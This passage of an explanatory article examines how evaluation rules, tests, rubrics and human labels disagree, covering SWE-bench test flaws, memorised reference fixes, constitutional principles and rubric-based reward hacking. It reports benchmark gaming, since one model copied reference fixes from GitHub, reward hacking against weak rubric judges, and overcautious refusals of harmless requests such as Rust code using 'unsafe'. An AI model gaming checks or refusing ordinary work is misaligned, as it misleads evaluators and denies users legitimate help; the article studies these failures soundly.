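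Other estimates of the share of wrong patches are lower. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that an average of 7.8% of accepted patches were wrong. It also cites a manual review of 251 patches from an older system, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed. A method that writes more tests will find more real faults, but its tests are also more likely to require something the issue doesn't specify.

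Both regrading studies include patches from one system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code. It solved 394 of the 500 tasks under the original tests, or 78.8%. The loosened tests would raise this to 87.8%, and the stronger tests lower it to 62.2%. If both sets of corrections were right, it would gain 45 tasks and lose 83, for a score of 71.2%. The true score could be lower if some of the 45 newly accepted patches fail stronger tests, or higher if some of the 83 rejected patches were correct. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the published score, as they can in the Lean benchmarks. A weak test is more harmful when developers use it as a reward, because a model can learn to write patches that exploit it.

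### Models that remember the reference fix

When a test requires a detail that the description omits, a model can pass by guessing the detail, inferring it from the project's code or reproducing it from training data. SWE-bench uses projects whose code and release notes are widely available, so the training data may include the reference fixes.

OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. It added the parameter because it expected the hidden tests to check for it.

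OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so the researchers used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of it. In the strongest examples, GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its fix from the task's ID.

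In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such memories are. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and human experts checked its output for correct details it had not yet been shown. Every model tested showed clear evidence of memory on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the reference fix or the tests on more than 18%.

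They also tested whether this familiarity raises scores. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and rearranged and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so they probably didn't make the tasks harder. But the drop measures the overall benefit of knowing the project, and doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from tests with unstated requirements.

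Having memorized the reference fix is especially useful on overspecified tasks. A model can infer from the SymPy issue that *x* = 0 is missing, but the pylint issue gives no hint of the name `get_annotation`. If two models program equally well, the one that has memorized the fix will pass more of these tests. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training. Aggarwal and Hu suggest testing this directly by asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the project's code, and comparing the results across models released at different times.

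An agent with internet access can look up the reference fix instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference fixes from GitHub in 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. In their new version, agents can connect only to the model itself while they work, which prevents copying but not recall.

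## Written principles and human judgments of AI responses

Developers can't test medical advice or a refusal by running it, as they would a program, so they write down what a good response should do and have a language model check each response against the list. The rule consists of the written principles and the model that applies them. The reference label is a person's judgment, usually a choice between two responses. The target property is that one response is better than the other, or that a response is acceptable.

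Written principles are less independent of the labels than a valency table is. People write the principles, but the model that applies them has usually learned from human ratings, so it may share the annotators' habits.

### From a principle to a verdict

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, which trains a model using a *constitution*, a list of general principles such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model draws one principle at a time and uses it to criticise and revise its own responses. Later, it uses a drawn principle to decide which of two responses is better, and these decisions replace human choices. Because the model doesn't consider every principle each time, the method leaves open which principle should take priority when two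 conflict.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that general principles leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. They started from two more detailed documents. A *content policy* sorts requests into categories, and a *behaviour policy* states whether the model should comply with each category, refuse briefly, or refuse with sympathy, as with requests for methods of self-harm. They turned these policies into a reward in four steps:

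1. Break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no *propositions*, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's values".
2. Rank the combinations. If the model should refuse, a refusal without criticism is ideal, a refusal with criticism is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.
3. Have a grader model estimate the probability that each proposition is true of a response.
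4. Add a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences, which in this case covers only helpfulness.

For a prompt *p* and a response *c*, the total reward is

$$R(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the estimate for one proposition or one rank, and the weights $w_i$ are fitted so that better-ranked responses score higher. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to test the graders. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%, with the same policy behind both.

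A *rubric* is more specific still, because it lists criteria for a single prompt. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a judge model decides which criteria a response meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available, as Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. If a response earns 10 of 15 positive points but also meets a harmful criterion worth −5, its score is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

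### How people label responses

In most preference datasets, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, but the instructions vary widely. For HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers largely followed their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. For PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response and the safer response separately. In the HealthBench data used to test judges, physicians decide whether a response meets a criterion, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

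One annotator's choice is a noisy measure of what most people prefer. If 70% of annotators would pick response A, a randomly chosen annotator will contradict the majority 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three will do so 21.6% of the time.

Reward models usually handle this by giving each response a quality score *r* and assuming that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

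If 70% of annotators choose A over B, the fitted difference in quality is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The difference is the same whether every annotator was unsure or 70% firmly preferred A and 30% firmly preferred B. In the second case, the 30% may be applying a different standard rather than making mistakes.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example of how adding up votes can hide two consistent standards. It comes from PRISM, a dataset with annotators from many countries. Participants born in one region rated one model unusually highly, and those born in another rated a different model unusually low. The principles that best explained the first group's choices favoured concise answers, while those for the second often favoured more detail. The comparison used only 30 choices from one group and 80 from the other, all selected because they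 fitted the pattern, so it can't show what people in either region generally prefer.

### One question and two opposite verdicts

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The human verdict favours the first response, but a rubric written by a language model checks whether the arithmetic is right, so it favours the second and rejects the first for giving no number.

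The answer depends heavily on the missing information. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and to about 519,000 at 5%. If the user means to deposit 120,000 every year, the total at 3% is about 5.7 million. A response can therefore mislead the user even if its arithmetic is correct.

The disagreement could have three causes:

- *The principle is wrong.* Correct arithmetic is a sensible criterion for a question that supplies all the numbers. Using it alone for this question is a scope error.
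- *The model misapplies the principle.* A better rubric might require the response to ask for the missing rate. A judge could still accept the second response because it mentions that 3% is an assumption.
- *The label is noisy or follows another standard.* The annotator might have chosen carelessly, or might value caution more than most users, who could prefer a rough estimate to a question.

In this case, the evidence suggests that the principle gave the wrong verdict. Experts had written a rubric for the question without seeing either response, and it required a response to identify the missing rate and ask for it. That supports the human verdict, although ordinary users might also want an estimate.

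Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found clear cases where the judge misapplied a rubric. In one, a human-written rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that a response didn't contain it but chose that response anyway for its better explanation.

### Labels that contradict every relevant principle

Buyl and colleagues measured how often human choices depart from a list of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, followed the principle better. The principles are in *consensus* on a pair if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. Human labels contradicted the consensus in 28.9% of pairs with a consensus from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF.

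Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. But the annotators did not have that text, because Buyl and colleagues chose the principles after the annotators had judged the responses. They took the principles from the seed statements of Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collects principles from the public.

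Some of the principles are questionable standards. One puts the common good above individual rights, and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare, so no response can follow both when they apply. A consensus can also rest on a single principle. In one pair, a user wants to find a rich man on a dating site and use him for his money. One reply discusses online dating and warns that the plan doesn't sound healthy. The other only suggests that the user might be happier doing something else. The principles against giving professional advice and against having a human-like identity both favour the second reply. The annotator chose the first reply, which other principles also favoured. If those principles had been missing from the list, the annotator's choice would have counted as arbitrary.

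GPT-4o may have misapplied some principles too. When asked only which response was better, it contradicted its own consensus in under 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted that consensus in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The other two models either had different standards or would have interpreted the principles differently. Buyl and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4o as a limitation.

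The human labels also contain noise. They contradicted the consensus in 28.9% of pairs, while two reward models trained on the HH-RLHF labels did so in 21.8% and 22.9%. A model can learn annotators' consistent preferences but not their random mistakes, so perhaps six or seven of the 28.9 percentage points are noise. Most of the rest would then be a real difference between the annotators' standard and GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

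Principles conflicted in a further 15–20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the human labels usually agreed with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with the one on free speech. Buyl and colleagues are troubled that a fundamental right ranks so low. However, the free speech principle opposes censorship "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", and this part of the dataset was collected to reduce harm. Annotators who value free speech could still have chosen the less offensive response.

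The ranking also depends on the question that annotators answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in the overall choices, and compared this ranking with those from the separate choices about helpfulness and safety. About 26% of the pairs of principles had the opposite order in the helpfulness ranking, and 32% in the safety ranking.

### Conflicts within a model specification

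A *model specification* is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's specification.

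Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68–77% of the responses, but they would have agreed on just over half if they had flagged responses at random at these rates. Fleiss's kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for three or more judges, was 0.42.

Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model wrote one. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. A more careful judge could not settle this, because the specification is unclear about whether accuracy covers omissions.

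In other cases, two principles conflict. Under OpenAI's specification, the model should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm. If a request has a legitimate research use but carries some risk, complying can break one principle and refusing can break the other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models' responses failed. These made up 1.1% of a random sample, but 5.1% of the requests on which the five models' responses differed most. When very different responses all fail, the specification is a likely cause. The size of the problem is uncertain, because the failure rate depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the group with the greatest disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

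Responses that comply with a specification can also differ greatly in quality. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safe alternatives and others offered nothing else, but the judges found them all compliant. A human choosing between two of these refusals would probably prefer the more useful one, though the specification contains no basis for that preference.

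### Refusals of harmless requests

Some refusals in the same study were clearly wrong. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute to a separate safety filter that screens for biological risks. Several larger models refused to write code using `unsafe`, an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, apparently because of the word itself rather than any danger. Smaller models from the same developers wrote the code.

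Human labels can also teach a model to refuse too much. Mu and colleagues compared three models using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness, which is high only if both are. The model trained with their written rules scored 97.1, the one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and the one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. The human safety labels apparently reduced usefulness more than they improved safety. Mu and colleagues explain that annotators without precise instructions may favour overcautious or judgmental responses.

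The comparison probably favours the rules, because OpenAI's policy determined both the propositions and which requests a model should refuse. It shows that the written rules conveyed the policy better than the human labels did, but not whether the policy is right about which requests to refuse.

### Principles inferred from labels

When users were at risk of self-harm, annotators in one of OpenAI's experiments preferred responses that included a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. The annotators were consistent, so collecting more labels from the same people would only have confirmed the preference.

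Findeis and colleagues developed a way to find such habits. Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces choices between responses, and their method works backwards. A language model sees pairs of responses with the human choice and proposes principles that would explain it. The program merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the human choices, and keeps the best. They used it to look for undesirable habits in three datasets. The figures below are the share of human choices that matched each principle, among the pairs where it applied:

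| Choose the response that ... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| puts neutrality above information | 50.0% | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The principle in the first row applied to about 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long response. The model was probably picking the longer response in each pair, which often contains more information, so this row doesn't prove that people like padding. The third row shows that labels from different sources can support opposite principles, since neutral answers tended to win in PRISM and lose in Chatbot Arena. The AlpacaEval figure in that row is based on only about 14 pairs.

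A principle can predict annotators' choices without being their reason for making them. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well. Someone still has to decide whether an inferred principle is a value worth keeping or a bias to remove.

### Model judges and expert judgment

With rubrics, the first step is to check whether the judge applies each criterion as a person would. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria, although the annotators were two of the paper's authors. The automatically produced labels in *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, matched human verdicts on 85.0% of a sample of 160. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges had accuracies from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of that benchmark, where guessing would score 50%.

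Reviewing a small sample of verdicts can't rule out errors. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 HealthBench verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, and neither found a mistake. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in 50 verdicts.

Agreement between model judges does not show that they agree with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rewriting rubrics more clearly, without using human labels, would improve five model judges. The data included HealthBench criteria with majority verdicts from physicians. After the rewriting, the judges agreed more often with one another but not more often with the humans. Clearer wording can lead every judge to the same reading of a criterion, which may differ from the physicians' reading.

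### Why a better judge can't repair a bad rubric

A judge can only apply the criteria in its rubric, so missing or misguided criteria limit even an accurate judge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured this limit in RubricBench by changing only the judge's rubric.

The figures below are the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the recorded human preference:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
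|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

These scores are low partly because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted, so a judge that favors length or formatting can score below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between columns is still fair because they use the same pairs. The model-written rubrics contained at most 54% of the criteria that experts considered essential. On safety questions, most of the methods that used these rubrics matched the human preference less than 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for human-written rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria about when to refuse.

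The way a rubric combines its criteria can also produce bad scores. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 points for each of four pieces of general advice, for a total of 26. A response that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10/26 = 0.38, while one that gives all four pieces of advice but never mentions an ambulance scores 16/26 = 0.62. Replacing a careless judge with a perfect one would not fix this, because a perfect judge would give exactly these scores every time and so reward the dangerous response more reliably.

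*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this problem in training. Models trained on a sum of clinical criteria met more of those criteria, but their responses were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by separate criteria from physicians. One response to an emergency didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that all the criteria in a group had to be met together. This recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone was not the cause. Because two thirds of the loss remained after the regrouping, the way the criteria were combined was probably not the only cause either.

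### Training with a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models served as a reference panel. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

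Errors by the judge were measured as the share of criteria credited since the previous checkpoint that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In many of the errors, a criterion had two requirements, such as naming a drug and its dose, and the judge gave credit when the response met only one.

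Results were similar on the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, which were not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

The strong judge therefore fixed most of the first problem. To look for faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's responses to 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model's responses to 78.4%. It also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

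| Quality, rated without the rubric | Change after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern because about 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain and less than 9% to errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A criterion that rewards a response for mentioning a treatment does not lower the score if the response also gives the wrong dose. The trained model wrote longer responses with more factual claims, including more false ones.

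Only models judged the comparison without the rubric, and they may simply be biased toward short answers. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the same conclusion using criteria from physicians, so having experts write the criteria may not be enough to prevent the problem. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench also goes to things a response should contain. The panel preferred the untrained model on HealthBench prompts too, even though the trained model's HealthBench score had risen.

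A better judge may not even produce a higher score on the same rubric. Plesner and colleagues trained models on HealthBench with a range of judges. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the reference judges. One very weak judge left the smallest model well below its untrained score. The final evaluation used the same kind of rubrics as the training, so the experiment could reveal bad judges but not bad rubrics.

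Changing the rubric used in training can greatly change a model's score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written using reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. In another study, reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out lowered it much less. The reversal result doesn't show how noisy rewards affect training in general, because a reversed criterion isn't noise.

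### Should the principles or the labels give way?

One view is that human judgments are the standard and principles are summaries of what people prefer. On this view, developers should change a principle when it leads to a response that people clearly reject, as with the savings question. Human judgments would also decide cases where principles conflict or none applies. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to court judges, who need some discretion because no set of laws settles every case in advance.

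The main objection is that labels reflect habits nobody would defend. A principle fitted to the self-harm labels would require the model to give everyone a US telephone number. Proponents also have to specify whose judgments count, since crowdworkers and physicians may disagree, as may people who prefer short answers and people who prefer detail.

The opposing view is that developers may use principles to correct labels. People can discuss a principle in public and apply it to every case, whereas an annotator's choice comes without reasons. Correcting a principle can also be easier. Mu and colleagues point out that fixing a flaw like the hotline preference often requires new labels, while their method only requires changing the rules. The objection is that someone has to choose the principles and decide what they mean. Two principles in the list of 21 contradict each other, and three capable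 models interpreted OpenAI's specification differently. If developers dismiss every label that contradicts a principle, they will never find out if the principle is bad.

When a written principle and a human label disagree, the disagreement is partly about what "better" means. If the better response is simply the one people prefer, a principle can correct a label only by predicting what people would choose with more care or information. If some responses are better regardless of what people prefer, for example because they are true or prevent harm, a label can be wrong even when every rater agrees on it.

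Philosophers have a method for resolving conflicts between principles and judgments in which either can be revised. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic and answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*, the point at which principles and judgments fit together and no longer need adjusting.

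Developers using this method would reject the hotline label, because few people would still prefer the US number after learning that the user lives elsewhere. The principle can also become more specific by requiring a number that works in the user's country. For the savings question, developers would change the principle from "the arithmetic is correct" to "if essential information is missing, ask for it before calculating". They would then test the new principle on other pairs. If people prefer an immediate answer when a user asks for a rough estimate, the principle needs an exception. Inverse Constitutional AI automates only half of this process, because it adjusts the principles to fit the labels but never revises the labels.

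Rawls relied on *considered judgments*, the ones people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. By this standard, a verdict that several physicians reach independently should count for more than one crowdworker's quick choice. The standard also supports the way Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected their rubrics. Two experts wrote criteria separately, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept those on which the two experts agreed.

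Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. If the principles and the labels both favour long, confident answers, they agree, and nothing prompts a revision. Different groups could also settle on different sets of beliefs, each consistent. Defenders reply that people should also consider rival principles and outside facts, an approach philosophers call *wide* reflective equilibrium. For medical advice, those facts would include whether patients understood the response and what happened to those who followed it.

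## How to find out whether the rule or the label is wrong

Outside facts, such as what happened to patients, can settle a disagreement between a rule and a label, but they are hard to collect. A developer whose rule rejects hundreds of reference labels can't investigate every one. The developer can use a short calculation to get a first estimate of how many of those labels are wrong, and then decide whether to start with the labels or the rule.

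### The chance that a rejected label is wrong

Suppose that 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and that the rule rejects 95% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. Of 10,000 labels, 200 are wrong, and the rule rejects 190 of them. It also rejects 490 of the 9,800 right ones. The chance that a rejected label is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{190}{190 + 490} \approx 28\%$$

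If the rule falsely rejects only 0.5% of the right labels, the 490 false rejections fall to 49, and the chance that a rejected label is wrong rises to 190/239, or about 79%. The labels are the same as before, but the developer should now suspect the label instead of the rule when the two disagree.

A rejected label is equally likely to be right or wrong when the rule makes 190 false rejections, which is 1.9% of the right labels. As a rough guide, a rejected label is more likely to be wrong than right only if the rule's false rejection rate is below the label error rate. This makes a clean dataset hard to improve. If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, then even with the better rule, just 16% of rejected labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels that the rule catches matters less. If the better rule caught half of them instead of 95%, the chance that a rejected label is wrong would fall from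 79% to 67%.

Developers seldom know any of these rates in advance, but they can count the labels the rule rejects and compare that count with the largest number that could be wrong. If the rule rejects 6.8% of labels and at most 2% of all labels can be wrong, then at most 29% of the rejections are justified. The old distance table rejected 97.2% of the GEOM-Drugs molecules, but only 0.18% of the molecules in the dataset were fragmented, so fragmentation can account for fewer than one rejection in 500.

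### Auditing only the disagreements

The obvious next step is to have experts examine every item on which the rule and the label disagree. Even if the experts never make a mistake, this can badly underestimate both error rates. Suppose that the rule and the label each give a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 items. The label is wrong on 50 and the rule on 100, and 40 of these are the same items:

| | Items | What the audit finds |
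|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | Nothing, because they agree |
| Only the rule wrong | 60 | 60 rule errors |
| Only the label wrong | 10 | 10 label errors |
| Both wrong | 40 | Nothing, because they agree |

The audit covers 70 items and gives error rates of 6% for the rule and 1% for the label. The true rates are 10% and 5%, because the audit misses 40 errors that the rule and the label share. These errors add equally to both rates, so the audit's difference between the rates is correct, but the rule appears six times as error-prone as the label when it is only twice as error-prone.

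An audit of rejections would also have missed the broken molecules in GEOM-Drugs that passed because the rule's list included their impossible valencies. OpenAI's audit of failed coding tasks could similarly miss tests that were too weak.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about the same problem in the 1990s, when laboratories began to use DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. They had to compare each new test with an older, imperfect one, which can make a good test look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, and the older test detects all of them but also flags 45 healthy people. A perfect new test would appear to miss 45 of 145 infections, or 31%.

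Laboratories tried to correct for this with *discrepant analysis*. They ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and used its result in place of the older test's. Where the first two agreed, they counted the result as correct. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes the new test look better than it is, even if the third test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, examined the size of the effect, and William Miller published a critique the same year subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right". The US CDC's *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002) cites both 1998 papers and a 1997 paper by Hadgu. It describes the practice as having been universal and recommends an independent standard instead.

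The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US agency that regulates medical tests, works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The two tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test sides with the new test on eight of them. These are the resulting estimates of the new test's accuracy:

| | Compared with the older test | After discrepant analysis | Compared with the truth |
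|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition who test positive | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| People without it who test negative | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 174 of 174 (100%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |

The correction moved the first estimate further above the truth, and the second from below the truth to above it. Both tests were wrong about the same seven people, six of whom had the condition. Nobody retested these seven, so the new test's wrong results for them were counted as correct. The nine disagreements also exaggerate the contrast between the tests. The older test was wrong in eight of them and the new test in one, but over all 220 people the older test made 15 errors and the new test made 8.

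Discrepant analysis can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it can only raise the new test's apparent agreement. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it too. In this example, coin flips would raise it from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

The agency knew of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone. Its remedy is to use the best available method on at least some of the agreements as well, for example on all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. In the earlier case of 1,000 items, the rule and the label agree on 930. If experts examine 200 of these at random, they should find about nine on which both are wrong. Scaling up gives

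$$9 \times \frac{930}{200} \approx 42$$

shared errors, which puts the rule's error rate at 10.2% and the label's at 5.2%. The experts judge 270 items instead of 1,000. A sample of 200 still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 25 shared errors in either direction, but that is better than assuming there are none.

Investigating disagreements is still useful if the results don't replace the original comparison. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reports what further examination of the discordant samples found, but calculates the test's accuracy from the uncorrected results. A team auditing a benchmark could likewise publish the original table of agreements and disagreements next to its corrections.

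### Estimating error rates without an arbiter

When no reliable arbiter exists, or the experts are too expensive, statisticians can estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. They use *latent class models*, which treat the true answer as a hidden (latent) category. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews the early methods.

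A simple version needs three sources of verdicts, such as a rule, a label and a language-model judge. Call their error rates $e_R$, $e_L$ and $e_J$, and assume that each source is as likely to be wrong about a correct output as about an incorrect one. Two sources disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the rule and the label disagree on a share of items

$$D_{RL} = e_R(1-e_L) + e_L(1-e_R)$$

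which rearranges to

$$1 - 2D_{RL} = (1-2e_R)(1-2e_L)$$

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. All three disagreement rates are observable, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the rule is

$$(1-2e_R)^2 = \frac{(1-2D_{RL})(1-2D_{RJ})}{1-2D_{LJ}}$$

The result is only as good as the assumption that errors are unrelated. Suppose that the rule is wrong on 10% of items, the label on 5% and the judge on 8%. The table compares the estimates when all errors are unrelated with those when the rule and the label share 40 errors per 1,000 items, as in the audit example:

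| | True error rate | Estimate, all errors unrelated | Estimate, rule and label share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10% | 10% | 6.3% |
| Label | 5% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Judge | 8% | 8% | 11.6% |

When the rule and the label share errors, the method is almost as misleading as the audit of disagreements. It also ranks the judge last, although the judge is more accurate than the rule. The rule and the label agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, and the equations can fit this only by assigning both a higher accuracy. When the judge correctly contradicts them both, the method counts the judge as wrong. More data wouldn't help, since these estimates already use the exact disagreement rates.

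Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, for clinicians who had recorded the same patients differently. It handles any number of categories and gives each annotator a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess. It then updates the answers, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The method returns a probability for each item, so a developer can see which labels are most doubtful. Like the simple version, it assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed.

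Hui and Walter found a way to manage with only two sources, provided that both have judged two groups of items. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the model. If a share *p* of the outputs in a group is correct, the chance that the rule and the label both accept an output is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p\,s_R\,s_L + (1-p)\,f_R\,f_L$$

where *s* is the chance that a source accepts a correct output and *f* the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. Similar equations cover the other three combinations of verdicts. The four shares add up to 100%, so one group supplies three independent numbers, while there are five unknowns (*p* and two rates for each source). A second group supplies three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own *p*, which makes six of each.

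The method requires the two groups to contain different shares of correct outputs, which is easy to arrange by drawing one group from easy problems and the other from hard ones. It also requires each source to have the same error rates in both groups, but the error rates of hand-written rules often differ between groups. For example, the distance table rejected far more valid atoms in GEOM-Drugs than in QM9.

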